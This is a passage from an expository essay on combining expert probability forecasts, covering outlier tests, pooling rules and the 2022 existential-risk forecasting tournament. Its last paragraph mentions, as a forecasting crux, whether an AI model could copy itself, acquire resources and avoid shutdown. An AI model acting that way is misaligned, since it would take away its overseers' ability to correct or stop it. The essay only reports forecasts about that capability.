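| Mixture, very different units | 0.921 | 0.992 | 0.954 | 0.997 |

With low fit and short records, the common estimate was better than separate estimates even when the units were very different. With high fit, there was less noise to average away, and the common estimate was up to a third worse. The mixture was better than separate estimates in every setting tested, although the gains were small when records were long.

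Their three applications show how much the methods differ on real data:

- For house prices, the common estimates reduced the median squared error by up to 3% compared with separate ones. Shrinkage methods, which pull each area's estimates towards the average, reduced it by up to 5%.
- For consumer prices, where separate estimates beat common ones, mixtures did better still. They beat the separate estimates for up to 96% of the categories.
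- Stock returns, where common estimates beat separate ones, are so hard to predict that most methods couldn't beat each stock's own historical average for a majority of stocks, although some shrinkage methods did.

Pesaran and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case. Forecasts from separate estimates were often either the most or the least accurate for a particular unit, whereas mixtures were rarely the least accurate.

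The units in these applications are cities, price categories and stocks, each with its own outcome, whereas forecasters who answer the same survey question all predict the same outcome. The closest equivalent for a forecaster panel is correcting people's habitual errors. An analyst could subtract each person's own average past error, a common average, or something in between. The simulations suggest that a correction in between is the safest when records are short. They do not cover opinion pooling, the step of combining the corrected forecasts into a single number.

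### Differences too small to matter

In the poolability test, forecast accuracy determines how much heterogeneity is acceptable, while in Kutta and Dette's test of approximate homogeneity the analyst sets a tolerance. It is hard to work out how precisely the data measure the distance between individual parameters and their mean when errors are correlated over time and across people, because the variance of the estimated distance depends on all of those correlations.

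They compute the distance repeatedly, using the first part of the record and then progressively more of it, and measure its uncertainty by how much the results fluctuate. The unknown variance affects the distance and this measure in the same proportion, so it cancels when the analyst divides one by the other. The test therefore doesn't need a model of the common shocks, but it needs many units and long records, which rules out most surveys of experts.

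The null hypothesis is still that the differences are within the tolerance, so the test is easy to pass with a short record. An analyst who wants positive evidence that forecasters are similar has to start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the differences exceed the tolerance, as medical researchers do when they test whether a generic drug works as well as the original. The five forecasters with eight questions each couldn't come close to passing such a test, since their data were consistent with a variance anywhere between 0 and 1.4.

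### How many forecasters an average needs

Averaging forecasts can also work well when the forecasters are unequal. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, calculate how the squared error of an average changes with the number of forecasters k. Taking the average over all possible groups of size k, the error relative to that of a single forecaster is

$$\frac{MSE(k)}{MSE(1)} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

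where ρ is the average covariance between two forecasters' errors divided by the average variance. The formula holds even if some forecasters are better than others or some pairs are more alike. The part that shrinks as the group grows is 1 − ρ. The rest is error that the forecasters share, and it remains however many people join.

They estimated ρ from the US survey for 1968 to 2023:

| Forecast | ρ | 5 forecasters | 15 forecasters |
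|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, one quarter ahead | 0.801 | 0.841 | 0.815 |
| Output growth, four quarters ahead | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.580 | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.630 | 0.704 | 0.655 |

Averaging helps more with inflation because the forecasters' errors are less alike. Whatever the value of ρ, five forecasters achieve 80% of the possible gain and ten achieve 90%. For inflation one quarter ahead, going from ten forecasters to a thousand would lower the relative error only from 0.62 to 0.58. Diebold and colleagues add that larger surveys still aren't wasteful, because the formula describes the average group and one group of five may be much worse than another.

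A less accurate forecaster can also be worth including. Suppose that A and B each have an error variance of 1, and that their errors have a covariance of 0.8 because they use similar models. C has a higher error variance, 1.3, but a covariance of only 0.5 with each of them. The average of A and B has an expected squared error of 0.90, and adding C with equal weight lowers it to 0.77. Equal weights are optimal here because each person's variance and covariances add up to the same total, 2.3. A test showing that C is less accurate than A and B would therefore be correct, but dropping C would make the pooled forecast less accurate.

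### Whether disagreement counts as uncertainty

Someone who uses an average forecast also needs to know how wrong it might be. The average error of the individual forecasters and the error of their average are linked by an identity. In each period, with A as the outcome and F̄ as the average forecast,

$$\frac1N\sum_i (A - F_i)^2 = (A-\bar F)^2 + \frac1N\sum_i (F_i-\bar F)^2$$

The last term is the forecasters' disagreement. The identity also applies to probabilities if A is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. For the five invented forecasters whose probabilities ran from 0.1% to 50%, the linear pool is 12.5% and the disagreement is 0.036. If the event doesn't happen, the pool's squared error is 0.016 and the average individual squared error is 0.052. If it does happen, the pool's error is 0.765 and the individual average is 0.802. The pool's squared error is therefore lower than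 the individual average by about 0.036 either way, although it isn't necessarily lower than the best forecaster's.

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2020), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policymaker's measure of the uncertainty of a combined forecast should include disagreement among the forecasters. They treat the policymaker as relying on a typical forecaster drawn at random from the panel. They compare this measure with the past error of the average forecast, which leaves out nearly all disagreement when the panel is large, and with a benchmark that the economists Reifschneider and Tulip developed for the Federal Reserve, which averages the forecasters' individual root mean squared errors.

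Suppose that the error all forecasters share has variance 1, and that private errors have variance 0.2 for half of a large panel and 1.8 for the other half. The root mean squared error of the average forecast is then 1.00, the Federal Reserve's measure is 1.38 and Lahiri and colleagues' measure is 1.41. The Federal Reserve's measure and Lahiri and colleagues' differ only if some forecasters' private errors vary more than others', so testing whether the two are equal also tests forecaster homogeneity. This test compares error variances, whereas Swamy's compares regression parameters. Lahiri and colleagues applied it to the US professional survey and a survey of consumers, and rejected equal variances at the 1% level for several horizons. However, the gap between the two measures is small in this example, and a statistically significant rejection doesn't imply a large one.

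The bigger question is whether to count disagreement as part of the uncertainty at all. If the average forecast has a long record of errors with a standard deviation of about 1, a 95% interval based on a standard deviation of 1.41 would contain the outcome more than 99% of the time, which makes it too wide for the average forecast. Lahiri and colleagues also appeal to model averaging, where statisticians count the spread between rival models as part of their uncertainty. That argument is stronger when forecasters disagree because they hold different theories, only one of which can be right, since averaging won't cancel the error of choosing the wrong theory. It is weaker when they disagree because of private noise, which does average out.

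For an event with no track record, an analyst can calculate how much forecasters disagree but not the error they share, which may be much larger. That happened in the Japanese currency survey, where the companies disagreed but all underestimated the yen's average six-month rise.

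## One outlying forecaster: what the tests detect and what the averages do

Adding forecasters to the panel makes Swamy's test more powerful when all of them differ a little, but less powerful when only one differs from the rest.

### One unit too high

Suppose N forecasters each answer 10 questions, with independent errors that have a known standard deviation of 1. Everyone has the same average gap from a benchmark, except one person whose log-odds are one unit higher. That person answers 2.7% where the others answer 1%, and 23% where the others answer 10%.

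Set the ordinary forecasters' true gap to 0 and the outlier's to 1, so that the panel's average is 1/N. The outlier is then 1 − 1/N above the average, and each of the other N − 1 people is 1/N below it. The squared gaps add up to

$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)^2 + (N-1)\,\frac{1}{N^2} = 1-\frac1N$$

The dispersion statistic multiplies each squared gap by the number of questions, so the outlier raises the statistic's expected value by 10(1 − 1/N). This increase, called the non-centrality, is 9 in a panel of 10 and stays below 10 however many people join. The table gives the resulting power at the 5% level. The last column is for a test on the largest single gap, explained below.

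| Forecasters | Non-centrality | Standard deviation of the statistic under homogeneity | Critical value | Power of the dispersion test | Chance that the largest-gap test flags the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 16.9 | 51% | 58% |
| 30 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 42.6 | 32% | 49% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 14.1 | 123.2 | 17% | 37% |
| 170 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 200.3 | 14% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 44.7 | 1,073.6 | 8% | 19% |

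The dispersion test loses power as the panel grows because every ordinary forecaster adds noise to the sum. The same outlier raises the statistic by about two standard deviations in a panel of 10 but by only 0.7 in a panel of 100, where chance variation among the other 99 can easily hide the increase. In a panel of 1,000, the test rejects 8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected if everyone were the same.

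The random-coefficient model also describes such a panel badly. If 99 of 100 forecasters have a true gap of 0 and one has a gap of 1, the variance of the gaps is 0.01, so the model treats forecasters as differing by a standard deviation of 0.1, which describes none of them. If the analyst uses the model to estimate the outlier's true gap, it gives the outlier's own record a weight of only 9%, which shrinks the estimate from about 1 to about 0.1.

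Pooling is still more accurate on average for this panel. It adds a squared error of about 0.01 per person, compared with 0.1 for separate estimates. But for the outlier, pooling adds a squared error of 0.98, nearly ten times as much as using their own record.

### Testing the largest gap

An analyst who suspects a single outlier can test for one directly by dividing each forecaster's gap from the panel average by its standard error and checking whether the largest result is too large to be chance. The threshold has to allow for the number of forecasters, because in a panel of 100, at least one ordinary forecaster will be 0.85 or more from the average by luck half the time. The usual (Bonferroni) correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of forecasters, so with 100 forecasters a gap has to be significant at the 0.05% level.

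With 30 forecasters, this puts the threshold at a gap of 0.98. The outlier's expected gap is 0.97, so the test finds the outlier about half the time. With 100 forecasters, the threshold is 1.10 and the expected gap is 0.99, so the chance falls to 37%. (The last column of the table counts only cases where the test finds the outlier. Chance rejections caused by an ordinary forecaster add about three percentage points to the test's power.) This test also identifies the outlier, and it loses power much more slowly than the dispersion test because the threshold rises slowly as the panel grows. An 80% chance of detecting the outlier among 100 forecasters requires about 19 questions per person with the largest-gap test and about 41 with the dispersion test.

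In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) compare a chi-squared test, which works like the dispersion test, with a test on the largest value. If one of p groups deviates by A standard errors, the chi-squared test is reliable only if A is at least about p<sup>1/4</sup>, and the largest-value test only if A is at least about √(2 log p). With 10,000 groups, these thresholds are 10 and 4.3. With 100 they are almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0, and the constructed outlier is 3.2 standard errors out. The advantage of the largest-value test is therefore modest except in very large panels.

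The chi-squared test is better when the differences are spread evenly over many people. Arias-Castro and colleagues find that it is close to optimal when at least about √p of the p groups deviate, or 10 out of 100. The largest-value test is optimal when no more than about p<sup>1/4</sup> deviate, or three out of 100. These boundaries come from results for very large p, so they are only a rough guide for a panel.

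For cases in between, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a method called higher criticism. It counts the forecasters whose gap from the average exceeds a threshold, compares the count with what chance would produce, and repeats this for every threshold. Among 100 identical forecasters, about 5 should be more than 1.96 standard errors from the average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If 12 are, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations, even when none of the 12 is remarkable individually. Higher criticism uses the threshold where this excess is largest.

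Higher criticism is risky to use on forecasters because their errors are often correlated. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) reports that even weak dependence drastically changes its null distribution. The largest-value test can keep its error rate under any form of dependence, but it needs the correct standard error for each gap, allowing for common shocks. If shocks that affect everyone equally cause half of the error variance and the analyst allows for them, the chance of finding the outlier among 100 forecasters is 83% instead of 37%, and the power of the dispersion test is 38% instead of 17%.

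### A second outlier can hide the first

So far we have assumed that the noise level is known. In a survey with one question per person, the noise can only be estimated from the spread of the answers, which includes any outlier. Grubbs' test, the standard test for one outlier, divides the largest gap from the mean by the sample standard deviation. Two outliers pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation, so each can make the other look normal, an effect called masking.

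A second outlier can completely hide the first from the Grubbs test. In a panel of 15, a single outlier can have a Grubbs statistic of up to 3.61, far above the 5% critical value of 2.55. If two people give the same outlying answer, neither can have a statistic above 2.46, even if they answer 99.9% and everyone else answers 0.1%. This limit depends only on the size of the panel, and the test can't detect such a pair in a panel of fewer than 17.

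NIST, the US standards agency, warns that running Grubbs' test repeatedly, removing one outlier each time, can fail because masking may stop the search at the first step. The generalised ESD (extreme studentized deviate) test avoids this problem. The analyst sets a maximum number of outliers, then removes the most extreme answer and recalculates the mean and standard deviation, repeating this up to the maximum regardless of the early results. The number of outliers is the number of the last step at which the statistic exceeded its critical value. In a NIST example, this test finds three outliers where repeated Grubbs tests find none. For the 15 answers, removing one of the pair leaves the other with a statistic of 3.47, against a critical value of about 2.51, so the test finds both. NIST also recommends plotting the data, which is easy with 15 answers.

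Masking matters much less when each forecaster answers several questions, because the analyst can estimate the noise from how much each person's answers vary. A second outlier then makes the dispersion test more powerful. Among 100 forecasters, the test's power is 17% with one outlier that is one unit too high and 37% with two.

### Small groups of dissenters

Raiola and Salish study how power depends on the size of the deviating group. The reasoning behind their main result is simple. If M forecasters each deviate by d over T questions, and M is small compared with N, the dispersion statistic rises by about MTd². Its standard deviation under homogeneity is about √(2N). For the test to notice the group, the increase has to be comparable to the standard deviation, so the smallest detectable deviation is of the order

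$$d \approx \frac{N^{1/4}}{\sqrt{MT}}$$

Raiola and Salish call this the detection boundary and prove that it applies to Pesaran and Yamagata's test, Su and Chen's test and the variance test of Breitung and colleagues. If deviations shrink faster than this as the panel grows, all three tests end up rejecting no more often than they would under homogeneity. Near the boundary, Pesaran and Yamagata's test has more power if the deviating forecasters have unusually small errors, and Su and Chen's has more power if those errors are unusually large.

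When the number of questions per person stays fixed, as it does in most surveys, the deviating group has to be of order √N to be detected. For panels of 100, 170 and 1,000, √N is 10, 13 and 32. These aren't exact minimums, because the number needed also depends on how large the deviations are. With 10 questions, the dispersion test has a power of about 77% when only four forecasters among 100 are one unit too high. If a panel becomes four times as large, the number of dissenters has to double for the test to have the same chance of finding them.

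Raiola and Salish simulated 100 units with 10 or 100 observations each, and let the slopes of a small group deviate by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They adjusted the critical values so that every test had a 5% false-alarm rate. Power was close to 5% when fewer than about 10 units deviated, and rose quickly with more deviating units and with longer records. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since ten units that deviate by 0.3 add about as much to the statistic as one unit that deviates by 1.

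They also split the deviating units into two, four or nine groups with different slopes. Power fell slightly as the number of groups increased, but depended mostly on the total number of units outside the majority. For a forecaster panel, this means dissenters don't have to agree with one another to be detectable.

A single outlier is harder to detect than any of these. In the theorem, the deviating group can grow without limit as the panel grows, even if it becomes a tiny fraction of the panel, but a single outlier remains a group of one. The table shows that, with a fixed number of questions and a fixed deviation, power against one outlier falls towards 5% as the panel grows.

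The power of the dispersion test also depends on how far the outlier is from the group. With 100 forecasters, the power is 79% if the outlier is two log-odds units too high instead of one. Someone who gives 50% where everyone else gives 0.1% is 6.9 units away, and any test will find them if they do this on every question. But a test of average gaps can miss a person who is far from the group on only one question. Suppose 20 forecasters answer 10 questions, and one of them behaves like the rest on nine but is 6.9 units higher on the tenth, perhaps the one about catastrophe. That person's average gap is 0.69, and the dispersion test rejects homogeneity only 18% of the time. If the analyst estimates the noise from that person's own answers, the jump also multiplies the estimated variance by nearly six, making the person even harder to find.

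### What one answer does to the pool

A single outlying answer can have a large effect on the pooled probability. Suppose that nineteen people put the probability of an event at 0.1% and the twentieth puts it at 50%. In the second row of the table, the twentieth person's answer is one in a billion instead.

| Twentieth answer | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Average without the highest and lowest answers |
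|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.14% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 0.095% | 0.050% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When one person answers 50%, the linear pool is 26 times as high as the estimate everyone else gave, and that one answer accounts for 96% of it. The geometric mean of odds rises by a factor of 1.4. A panel would need about 500 people to keep a single answer of 50% from more than doubling the linear pool.

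If the outlier answers one in a billion, the linear pool falls by only 5%, because a low answer can remove at most its own share of the total. The geometric mean of odds falls by half, because one in a billion is 13.8 units below 0.1% on the log-odds scale, twice as far as 50% is above it. Researchers who choose the geometric mean because it resists high outliers should therefore also check for very low ones.

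An answer of zero makes this problem worse. A single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, so analysts commonly replace it with a small number. In the panel of 20, replacing a zero with one in a million gives a pooled estimate of 0.071%, while replacing it with one in a trillion gives 0.036%, about half as much.

Francis Galton defended the median in "One Vote, One Value" (1907). According to the chapter on his *Statistical Investigations* in the *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he reasoned that a majority of voters will think any estimate other than the median too high or too low. He complained that the average gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". A drawback of the median is that, if answers follow a normal distribution, an analyst needs about 57% more people for it to be as precise as the average.

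Trimming, which drops a fixed share of the answers at each end before averaging, gives up some precision for protection against outliers. Dropping the top and bottom tenth raises the variance of the average by only about 6% when the answers are normally distributed, and the protection holds as long as outliers make up less than a tenth of the panel at each end.

### Precedents from nuclear safety

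Safety engineers were combining expert estimates of very small probabilities long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once asked a panel of experts how often a reactor would lose the water that cools its core. In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, Brothers (2005) notes that some answers differed from the majority by several orders of magnitude, usually on the high side. The draft report had used geometric means, and Brothers approved. He argued that a simple average would let one person determine the result, and that "Olympic" scoring, which throws out the top and bottom answers, would be more drastic than necessary.

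Brothers also argues, on grounds of fairness, that a formula that lets one or two outliers dominate is as bad as a group discussion swayed by one or two dominant members. He regards every method as a compromise and doesn't claim that the geometric mean is always right. He thinks an average of equally weighted experts is justified only if their expertise is equally relevant to the question. He avoids the simple average partly because an overly cautious estimate could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. A regulator who worries more about underestimating the risk could accept his analysis and still choose the linear pool.

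An earlier dispute shows why an analyst should investigate what caused an extreme result before choosing a formula. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute separately estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. They ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, and the gap was often widest between the two groups' averages. The National Research Council explains that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest numbers dominate the arithmetic average.

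That explained the size of the gap between the averages but not why competent scientists with similar data had disagreed. Livermore's researchers eventually traced the gap to how the two studies had obtained the experts' inputs. After they allowed for this, it shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. A different pooling rule would have hidden much of the gap without revealing its cause.

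### When to trim

The clearest reason to drop an answer is that it's a mistake. Someone who means one half may type 0.5 in a box that asks for a percentage, and someone who has no idea may answer 50%. NIST advises against deleting an outlier without reason to think it is an error, and suggests robust methods that give outlying points less weight. If the survey isn't anonymous, the analyst can ask the forecaster. In the reactor study, experts heard one another's reasons and could revise their estimates before anyone combined them.

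Another reason to exclude a forecaster is that they aren't doing the job the panel asked for. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, distinguish proponents, who argue for one hypothesis, from evaluators, who weigh all the hypotheses and judge how credible each is. Both are useful, but only evaluators should supply the probabilities, and whoever runs the panel has to deal with an expert who can't or won't act as one. This criterion concerns how someone reached an answer, so it could exclude a proponent whose number is close to the median and keep an evaluator whose number is far from it. Budnitz and colleagues also want each evaluator to give both their own estimate and what they think the informed community would say. An expert who says 50% but puts the community's estimate at 0.1% knows they're an outlier and can explain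 why.

An analyst can also trim to improve calibration, which requires no judgment about individuals. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* concerns forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, for example over inflation rates. When forecasters disagree strongly, the linear pool of their distributions tends to be too wide, and dropping the forecasts at the extremes makes it narrower and better calibrated. When forecasters are individually overconfident and agree closely, the pool is too narrow, and dropping the forecasts in the middle helps. Whether trimming the ends helps depends on the panel, and an analyst can only find out from questions that resolve.

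Even a symmetric trimming rule can shift the result when probabilities are small. The invented forecasters A to E gave estimates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. Dropping A and E lowers the linear pool from 12.5% to 4.2%, because the rule removes the same number of people from each end but far more probability from the top. The geometric mean of odds only moves from 2.5% to 2.2%. Trimming a linear pool of small probabilities will almost always lower it, so it's important to fix the rule before seeing the answers.

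Removing forecasters because they failed an outlier test is worse than using a fixed rule, because whether an outlier's estimates count would depend mostly on luck. With 100 forecasters and 10 questions, the largest-gap test would remove the constructed outlier in about a third of panels.

### The outlier may be right

The 50% answer could also be the best in the panel. Nineteen people who have read the same reports may together have little more information than one of them has, while the twentieth may have seen something the others haven't. In the Japanese currency survey, trimming the extremes would have removed the forecast closest to the actual average, which came from the company that expected the largest six-month rise in the yen.

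If only one of the panel's views can be right, the case in which *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours the linear pool, a reader can ask how likely it is to be the outlier's:

| Chance that the outlier is right | Resulting probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 0% | 0.1% |

The linear pool corresponds to the first row, since it gives each of the 20 people an equal chance of being right. The geometric mean of odds, 0.14%, corresponds to giving the outlier a chance of about 1 in 1,200, which seems very low for someone qualified to join the panel. But if the analyst recruited the outlier because of their unusual opinion, even 5% may be too high. The median gives the outlier no chance of being right, or at least ignores how much it would matter if they were.

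Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a successful extreme prediction can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who take all the evidence into account seldom predict them, while people who rely on intuition predict them more often. Suppose half of all forecasters are careful and predict a market crash in 10% of years with a crash and 1% of years without one. The other half are rash and predict a crash in 30% of years whether or not one happens, so their warnings are no better than guesses. After a crash, three quarters of the people who predicted it will be rash.

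Denrell and Fang found support for this in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s published forecasts. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasts covered interest rates and inflation over three years, and the experts who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. This suggests that one spectacular success shouldn't earn a forecaster extra weight, but it doesn't show that dissenters are usually wrong about the event in question. A long record of ordinary predictions is better evidence, and in the example it would quickly separate the two groups, because rash forecasters keep predicting crashes that don't happen.

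Some panels of AI-risk specialists contain answers as far apart as the ones in these examples. An analyst can at least report the pool with and without the most extreme answers. For the panel of 20, the linear pool is 2.6% with the outlier and 0.1% without, so reporting both figures lets readers see that one person accounts for nearly all of the first.

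## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its two-camp follow-up

The main disagreement in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was between two large groups, rather than between one person and everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the Institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

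The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger about the recruitment. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert on which topic. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup (readers discuss these figures beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*), and many people in that movement see AI as a major threat. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to join. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who took part may worry more than superforecasters in general.

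### Four stages and two ways of paying

Participants first gave their forecasts privately. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants had to explain their reasoning, and their teammates voted on cash prizes for the most useful explanations.

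Rewarding accuracy was harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow. For questions about the next few years, the Institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs.

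A bonus paid in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters now, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and earned more the closer they came. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. However, that experiment used questions that resolved soon. Tournament participants also stated their own beliefs about the long-run risks. They earned nothing for these answers, but the published results mostly use them.

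Rose Hadshar and the Institute report the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it reduces the population below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
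| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio shrinks as the horizon lengthens, so some of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%.

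Giving more weight to people with high reciprocal scores would lower the pooled estimate considerably, since the median for AI extinction by 2100 among the top fifth was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. But that top fifth included only five experts. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's opinions rather than skill at predicting the future.

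### Why four months of argument changed so little

Between the private first stage and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds, from 2.5 to 2.1, so whether this counts as convergence depends on the scale. The experts' fall may also reflect events outside the tournament, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger doesn't think there was much convergence.

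Some participants blame the format. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and he would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the question in the meantime. Karger saw some productive exchanges, but also some in which an expert cited a book's estimate and a superforecaster dismissed it as one philosopher's opinion.

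Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The term meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something with comparably large effects. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The groups disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

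Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for why participants stood firm. Months of shared evidence should have changed the forecasts of ideal Bayesian reasoners. The lack of movement is less surprising if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions where a wrong forecast would never embarrass them. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

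This fits the data, but so does a less critical explanation. People can correct each other by pointing to the historical record on subjects that have one, such as asteroids. The evidence on AI extinction is mostly arguments, and two reasonable people can disagree about how far to trust an argument with several steps. An analyst cannot determine from either explanation which group's estimate to use.

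### The accuracy check

By mid-2025 some of the short-run questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Institute's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers 38 resolved questions out of 172, on AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

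Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and the least accurate group was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

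Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
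| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected and this affected all four. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' forecasts, which therefore overstates the evidence. The real weight of the evidence is closer to the factor of between 2 and 4 that any one outcome gives.

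The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, against an actual 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were presumably different people, but both expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were therefore closer to the outcome on AI but further off on climate technology, and the two groups had similar accuracy overall.

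### What equal accuracy means for the long-run estimates

The two groups had similar overall scores on these questions, so the scores give no reason to weight superforecasters more for their record or experts more for their knowledge of the subject. An analyst with no other reason to favour one group could weight them equally. For AI extinction by 2100, the two medians then give a linear pool of 1.7% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.1%.

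This doesn't mean that the long-run estimates are equally good. The Institute found correlations close to zero between a person's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so the check gives almost no reason to move towards either group's estimate. A weak correlation was likely anyway, because a score from a few dozen questions, several of which depended on the same surprise, is a noisy measure of skill. Karger had expected this result. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores is a different task from forecasting how institutions will respond to powerful AI over several decades, and even participants who disagreed strongly about risk had made similar short-run forecasts.

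Both groups' forecasts of AI progress were too low, so their average was too low as well. The groups' similar accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the truth lies between them. If faster progress means more risk, both long-run medians from 2022 may need to rise, though the near-zero correlations are a reason not to assume a simple link.

Waiting until 2100 won't do much to settle the disagreement between the two groups. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, which would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

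### Eleven against eleven

If the tournament's forecasters stayed apart because they debated too little, a smaller group that debated a single risk for longer should come closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the 11 concerned participants, who were all experts.

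The participants read, forecast, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

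Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The organisers therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

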